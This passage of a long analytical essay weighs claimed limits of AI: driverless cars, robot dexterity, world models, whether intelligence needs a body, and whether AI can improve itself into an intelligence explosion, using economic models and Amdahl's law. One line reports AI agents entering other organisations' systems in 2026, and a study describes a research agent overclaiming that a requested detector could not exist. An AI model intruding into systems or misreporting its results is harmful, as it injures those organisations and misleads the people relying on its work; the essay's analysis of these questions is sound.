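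In both comparisons, the human average includes drivers who were drunk, tired or distracted. That average is the right standard for deciding whether the cars make roads safer, but it is lower than the standard of an alert, sober driver, whom most people probably imagine when they hear "human-level driving".

### Maps and people behind the cars

Waymo's cars drive only within areas that the company has prepared. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) explains that human drivers map a new city before the service starts. Waymo therefore expands in patches, such as the nearly 250 square miles described in Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). The crash figures to June 2026 come from places with almost no snow, so Denver will be a harder test.

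The cars can also get advice from remote staff, such as where to go next, but the staff do not steer from moment to moment. The companies don't say how often this happens. Brooks says it happens every few miles but gives no measurement.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the service could depend on this help. Drivers there must treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign. Waymo said its cars could do so and had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm. The requests came faster than staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service. Brooks also describes an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a lorry outside his house while the driver was unloading a pallet. Brooks stood in its way each time, and he thinks any human driver would have understood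 the situation and turned round.

Crash rates don't count a car that stops and waits for advice, even though it may block an ambulance. Crash rates also don't show whether the business makes money. In September 2026, Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California, but its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

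### Whether Etzioni's warning sign has appeared

Etzioni anticipated this situation in the essay that *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces. He wrote that companies should deploy limited self-driving cars once the cars reduced accidents, but that only human-level driving would count as his warning sign.

By that standard, the sign has partly appeared. The cars crash less often than human drivers within their areas, but IIHS states that no existing car can drive itself under all conditions. By contrast, someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in Boston, drive it through snow on unfamiliar roads and deal with a fallen tree without calling anyone for advice.

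Self-driving cars are also a less informative sign than Etzioni hoped. He chose driving because it requires life-critical decisions in an unpredictable world, so success would suggest that general AI was closer. Waymo got much of the way with a system that is still narrow, by limiting where its cars go, fitting them with elaborate sensors and keeping people on call. General-purpose models learned to write software and prove theorems without learning to drive, so someone who tracked only self-driving cars would have missed most of the progress in AI.

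### Teaching robots to use their hands

Most robots that handle varied objects now learn from demonstrations. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, so it can already recognise a mug and understand "put the mug in the sink". People then operate robots by remote control while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. Developers train the model on these recordings much as they would train a language model, except that it learns to predict the robot's next movements instead of the next token, using the images and the instruction. Some systems measure the error differently.

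The trained model takes in new images several times a second and outputs the next short series of movements. It can fail when the robot drifts a few centimetres off the demonstrated path, because the cameras then show scenes that no demonstration contained.

Brooks quotes the robotics engineer Benjie Holson on what these recordings leave out. In a typical project, operators repeat a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. They feel no force at the robot's wrists, have no sense of touch, and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. Holson guesses from videos that the resulting precision is one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel.

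Robots trained this way have begun to work in new places. In April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, where it put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms. The company had collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including different robots and the web. Training on a wider variety of homes helped a great deal. With about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home. The researchers scored progress through each task, so a robot could score well without finishing.

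Longer jobs remain difficult for robots. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots attempted 50 household tasks in simulation. The best entry scored 26%, even though the scoring gave partial credit and entrants had 200 demonstrations of each task to learn from.

### Brooks's objection about touch

Brooks thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. Tesla and the robot company Figure announced plans to train humanoid robots on videos of people at work, which show where hands move but not how hard they press. He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn which movement to make in response to what they sense at each moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects robots' practical dexterity to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

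The match experiment shows that touch matters, but people can do a lot without it. For about two decades, surgeons stitched tissue with remote-controlled instruments that gave them almost no sense of force, so they judged tension by watching the thread and the tissue. Vision can therefore replace some touch, at least for an operator who already knows how materials behave.

In his September 2025 essay, Brooks pointed to 15 everyday challenges that Holson had proposed for humanoid robots. That December, Physical Intelligence trained its robots on several of them, including washing a greasy pan. The robots had two-fingered grippers and cameras but no touch sensors. After hours of demonstrations for each task, they succeeded in about half their attempts. This is better than Brooks's essay suggested, but far less reliable than a commercial kitchen would need.

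Figure has added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips. In January 2026 it released a video in which a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher for four minutes without help. A single successful run is not enough to estimate how often the robot fails.

Forecasts for humanoid robots vary widely. Scientific American contrasts Brooks, who expects the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years, with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called this "a few-years-away problem". Both have a commercial interest, since Huang sells the chips used to train such robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled robots for warehouses. For now the evidence favours caution because, according to Brooks, the companies' plans for robots in customers' homes all involved remote operators.

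### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, who argued that compounding errors would defeat language models, also thinks text contains too little of the physical world. In 2024 he compared a model's training text with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves have about two million fibres. If each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10^15 bytes,

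or about 50 times the 2 × 10^13 bytes of text that he attributed to a large model.

The ratio depends heavily on its assumptions. In later talks LeCun assumed only about one byte per fibre per second, and training sets had grown, so the two totals came out roughly equal. Much of what a child sees is also repetitive, and children who are born blind learn to reason and to handle objects, so visual data can't be essential. LeCun's broader point is stronger than this calculation, because people rarely write down things like how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, which a learner could find out by watching.

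His alternative is a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. The version he favours converts a picture into a summary s and predicts the new summary, s′ = P(s, a), that would follow an action a. It does not predict every pixel of the next picture, because details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and usually irrelevant. To act, the robot considers many possible sequences of actions and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the summary of a goal picture.

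Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 while LeCun worked there, is the main test so far. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from under 62 hours of robot recordings. Researchers ran 20 trials of each task on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data.

| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Pick it up and put it elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

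A robot model trained by imitation scored 15% and 10% on the second task. The video-trained system's results are encouraging given how little robot data it used. But researchers gave it pictures of the intermediate steps for the second task, which helps to explain why it did better there than on grasping alone, and it needed about 16 seconds to choose each action. The results show that prediction from video can guide simple movements in a new room, but not that this approach leads to general intelligence or that language models cannot reach it. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue the approach at his own company, AMI Labs.

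Brooks is sceptical of the wider enthusiasm for world models. He complains that people use the term to mean whatever suits them, and he calls it "wacky" to learn a world model from video games, whose source code already contains the geometry and physics. He and LeCun agree that text is not enough, but they disagree about the remedy. Video captures far more about the physical world than text does, but it does not directly record force.

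### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Whether these failures count against general AI depends heavily on the definition.

| Definition | Is physical skill required? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human brains | No |
| AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, by ten mental abilities | No |
| The threshold in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, every task done better and more cheaply than by workers | Yes |
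| Etzioni's human-level AI | Yes |

The famous warnings were about superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition and be unable to make an omelette, just as Stephen Hawking remained a great physicist after he lost the use of his hands. Clumsy robots are therefore poor evidence that superintelligence is far off. A critic who cites them has to show that a mind cannot learn to reason well without a body.

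Brooks and others have long suspected something like this, but the mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against it, because models without bodies solved problems that almost no person can solve. Although the models learned from text written by people with bodies, that would mean only that someone needed physical experience and that a machine can use the results.

A system without a body can still do harm. Software can break into computers, move money and persuade people, and it can pay people to do what it cannot. The AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 did so without physical bodies.

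Other claims depend on physical skill. Machines cannot take over all human work while people still have to lift patients, repair pipes and pick fruit. AI could manage without people altogether only if robots could build and maintain power stations and chip factories. Progress in fields such as biology would also be slower than in mathematics if people had to carry out every experiment. So a forecaster can expect superhuman research soon and the full automation of labour much later without contradiction.

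Machine learning has partly overcome the stated limit on physical work. Driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers within the areas they serve, but robots still handle unfamiliar objects unreliably, and nobody has shown one that can do ordinary household chores without help.

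## Choosing problems and improving AI without people

Of the limits that critics list, the inability to choose problems and improve AI without people bears most directly on superintelligence. A machine doesn't need a body to do AI research. If it could do all of that research, people would no longer set the pace of progress, and I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion would apply.

Oren Etzioni held that machines did only "the last mile of learning". *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces his example of what people do before that, in which someone learns to drive. The learner wants independence from their parents, so they decide to take lessons and practise at weekends. They set a target, such as better parallel parking, notice that the angle was wrong this time, and remember what the instructor said about the mirrors. In 2020 Etzioni thought machines were nowhere near doing any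 of this. Dubhashi and Lappin had made a related complaint in 2017, that no learning algorithm worked in a self-improving loop.

These complaints cover several abilities, which AI systems have acquired at very different speeds. A project on why networks forget old skills would need all of them:

| Ability | In the project on forgetting |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a set task | Run a given test on twenty models and tabulate the results |
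| Breaking a task into parts | Work out what data, code and test runs the project needs, and in what order |
| Designing the experiment | Find a comparison that would tell two explanations apart |
| Choosing the question | Decide that forgetting deserves six months of work |
| Improving the system | Use the findings to build a better AI researcher |

### Set tasks and their parts

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* covers the announcement and reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene.

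OpenAI also counted 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A day an agent spends on a useless experiment raises the ratio as much as a day that leads to a discovery.

Results on fixed tests are stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Developers' own reports also show models beating people given 8 to 40 hours for optimisation problems, such as making a program train faster, though the models still did badly at complex debugging.

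Etzioni never denied that machines could do a task once people had defined it. These tasks have grown from fitting one network to one data set in 2020 to several days of programming and experiments now. The criticism no longer holds for defined tasks. It still partly holds for breaking tasks into parts, because agents can plan long jobs but often need help to finish them.

### Two research questions and six days

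Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve, such as training speed, so they cannot show whether it could design a study. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave an agent the central question from each of two papers. Researchers had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agent could not look up the answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues later asked each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, to review what the agent wrote.

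One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble what it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

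Both papers failed on their research. The original authors scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' own first attempts, but they tested them on small or artificial data sets, got weak results, and gave up on them. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, although it had more than 100 hours left, and then argued that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. The reviewer called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail.

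The agents also handled criticism badly. One of the AI reviewers available to them, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, rejected every draft over fifteen rounds. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but never started again with a new approach. Each left more than half of its model budget unspent.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws the experts did, which is encouraging for developers. If a model can recognise bad research, its judgements could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, much as a checking program does in mathematics. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive.

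Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leading members were known for doubting that self-improvement would soon lead to superintelligence. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, so a fault in one company's model is unlikely to explain them. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

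Some AI-written papers have done better with ordinary reviewers. In 2025, AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But this is weak evidence of research ability. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

The criticism about designing experiments holds only in part. Agents propose reasonable hypotheses and test them competently, but in this study they drew large conclusions from tests too small to support them.

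### Etzioni's first warning sign

The original authors, not the agents, wrote the questions in that study. The first of Etzioni's canaries was a program that could formulate its own learning problems.

Etzioni's description of machines as spoon-fed was already out of date when he wrote it. *Response to Oren Etzioni* pointed out that GPT-2's developers had given it a large part of the internet to read. Developers now also have models invent their own practice problems and check the solutions. In a limited sense, those models formulate learning problems, but people still decide which skills they should practice and whether those skills are worth having.

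The best evidence that models can make such choices comes from Anthropic, which took sessions of its researchers working with Claude and compared their decisions about what to do next with a model's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is a real gain in judgement, but the models were choosing steps within a project that a person had already decided to pursue. Choosing the better of two next steps is easier than noticing that the whole project is a dead end, which the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues never did.

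OpenAI also treats choosing research questions as a separate achievement. Fortune (2026) reports that the "automated AI researcher" the company hopes to have by March 2028 would set its own research questions, while its current intern works on tasks that people define. By OpenAI's timetable, Etzioni's first sign was therefore still about eighteen months away in September 2026.

That is much sooner than Etzioni's essay implied, since he thought machines were decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old child. If a machine that chooses good questions can also help build its successor, it also leaves little of the "ample time" he expected between the first sign and general AI. For now, this limit holds, because people chose the question in all of these cases.

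### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who later created the ARC puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay that even a machine with all these abilities would not set off an intelligence explosion. The essay circulated under two titles, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the idea of a self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

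**Intelligence is situational.** Chollet argued that a mind is adapted to one body, one environment and one set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence. He concluded that improving a machine's brain alone could not make it arbitrarily intelligent.

Yudkowsky replied that people can solve a far broader range of problems than an octopus can, which is why they have walked on the Moon. He accepted that any mind needs some experience to master a new situation, but denied that it must need much. People built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries, but AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, surpassed them after three days of playing against itself.

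This disproves the claim of impossibility, but Go was an unusually favourable case because a program can simulate the game perfectly and play it millions of times. An AI researcher has to train networks to find out whether an idea works, which takes time and chips. Chollet's premise is still persuasive wherever experience is slow or expensive to get.

In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's claim that "currently, our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence." People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve all its problems. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and little knowledge to work with. Most human intelligence lies in books, tools and institutions, so building a superhuman AI takes a whole civilisation. That AI could not build a better one alone, just as a single person could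 not.

Yudkowsky answered that people differ too little in intelligence for the most brilliant of them to show what a much better mind could do. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but it would be a mistake to infer that people can't. He also denied that many minds always beat one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Yudkowsky then imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He thought progress would certainly speed up, though perhaps only fiftyfold.

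Yudkowsky's figure of fifty is a guess, and he did not claim it was more than that. But the thought experiment turns Chollet's premise into something researchers can measure, namely how much faster AI research goes when thinking takes few resources and everything else stays the same.

According to Chollet, civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving, and this has produced steady, linear progress rather than an explosion. Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, although science had become a far larger enterprise. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. Whenever one part of a system improves itself, other parts hold it back, so Chollet concluded that no complex real-world system grows exponentially.

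Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has done that. He broadly agreed that recent science has not sped up, but blamed the way people organise it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who agreed with other parts of Chollet's essay, thought science does accelerate, because it produces its own tools. Computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers.

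The world economy refutes Chollet's general claim, but it supports Yudkowsky less than it appears to. For most of its history, the economy grew along with the number of people working in it, so it does not show what a self-improvement loop would do if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Chollet's observation about science is also weak evidence for his side, because whether progress looks linear depends on how one measures a discovery.

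### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He took this as proof that general intelligence does not exist.

Coin flips illustrate the theorem. Suppose that every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the next flip is as likely to be tails as heads, so no method of prediction can be right more than half the time on average. Learning from past flips is useless because they carry no information about future ones.

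Yudkowsky compared this with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous. If a coin has some fixed but unknown bias and has come up heads M times and tails N times, then

P(next flip is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 151/227, or about 0.67. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 0.73. If the coin is fair, the estimate soon settles near 0.5, and the rule has lost very little. A person is more general still. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate only approaches one third, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each flip.

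None of these predictors beats chance across all possible sequences. But the actual world is full of patterns, so some predictors handle many more cases in it than others. The theorem rules out only a mind that would excel in every conceivable universe, and nobody had predicted one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign", though he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay. The argument also applies equally to people and chimpanzees, so if it were sound, it would show that people are no more generally intelligent than chimpanzees. Chollet's own definition of intelligence, published two years later, allows some systems to be more general than others.

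### When improvement feeds on itself

Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky gave a number that could decide between them. Economists have since done so with a fairly simple model.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the self-improvement loop can run through a whole laboratory of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, and need not be one program rewriting its own code. Each round of improvement only has to increase the capacity for the next. AI's participation in AI research therefore does not show that the loop sustains itself.

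Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computation to train an equally capable model. Suppose that each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of A over the long run. Suppose also that each doubling of A makes AI systems capable enough to add k doublings of research effort, even if nobody hires more people or buys more chips. One doubling of A then leads to r × k further doublings, and progress accelerates by itself only if

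r × k > 1.

In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1 − rk) times as long as the one before. If rk is 0.8, each takes about 15% longer, and the tenth takes three and a half times as long as the first. If rk is 1.2, each takes about 13% less time, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into less than eight times the length of the first. Physical limits would end the doublings long before that, but a great deal of progress could come first.

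I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In this model, it follows only if improvements do not become harder to find too quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that improvements do become harder to find in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research. Chollet was right about that pattern, but it does not settle the question, because the products of those industries did not do the research that improved them.

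Progress can also speed up for a time without meeting the condition, so a burst of rapid progress does not prove that the loop has taken hold. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that if more contributors work in parallel and share their results, improvements can arrive faster even while each takes more work.

### An estimate for 2026

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1.

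To estimate k, they measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling A raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For k to exceed 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, at which productivity would have risen nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration was probably not under way, though they thought the effect of each point was growing.

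The fourfold figure is unreliable because, according to gentic.news, it is the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff, and people judge their own productivity badly. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high. If so, the true value of k is even further below the threshold.

The estimate of r could be wrong in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Putting each into their calculation, and keeping everything else the same, gives very different answers:

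| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | r × k |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 |

The highest estimate already meets the condition. That estimate may not belong in the same calculation, because research effort has probably been growing faster too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The model shows what researchers need to measure, but the data are too poor for it to rule out acceleration with any confidence.

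### What slows the loop down

Anthropic has found one of Chollet's bottlenecks inside its own offices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company now produces code faster than its people can review it. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

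In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. By the same law, even if that 26% had taken no time, the whole would have gone only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest, so the true gain may be larger. But the calculation fits Anthropic's separate finding that its progress had shown no sustained twofold acceleration.

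Computing power limits AI research, and better agents cannot remove that limit by working harder. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing on experiments and the rest on the final training of the models it released. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI agents would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. One of the main disagreements in this field is how far good ideas can replace experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the existing attempts to measure this as inconclusive.

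Improvement may also run out in the areas where AI helps most. Agents are best at problems where a program can check the answer, such as making code run faster. If the code already runs at half its maximum speed, its speed can only double. Other parts of AI research, such as finding a new kind of neural network, have much more room for improvement but are harder to check. AI research could therefore speed up sharply and then stall, or produce models that are excellent at programming and mathematics but no better than before at most other jobs.

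Kirgis and colleagues found a small example of failed self-improvement. After their trial runs, they gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, the records of what had gone wrong and asked it to redesign the software around the research agent. It made sweeping changes based on a single case, showing the same poor judgement about evidence as the agent, and fixed none of the underlying problems.

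Other systems have improved themselves in narrower ways. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, keeps the versions that score better on programming tests. People chose those tests, and some parts of the search stay fixed. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

METR reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, which is evidence for faster change. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic had already estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each improvement could be harder than the last even if a machine did all the research.

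The claim that no algorithm works in a self-improvement loop is partly out of date. AI systems now write most of the code at one leading developer and do much of the work on their own successors, which no AI system did in 2017. But people still choose the questions and check the results, and the best available estimate, though weak, is that the loop is not strong enough to accelerate without them.
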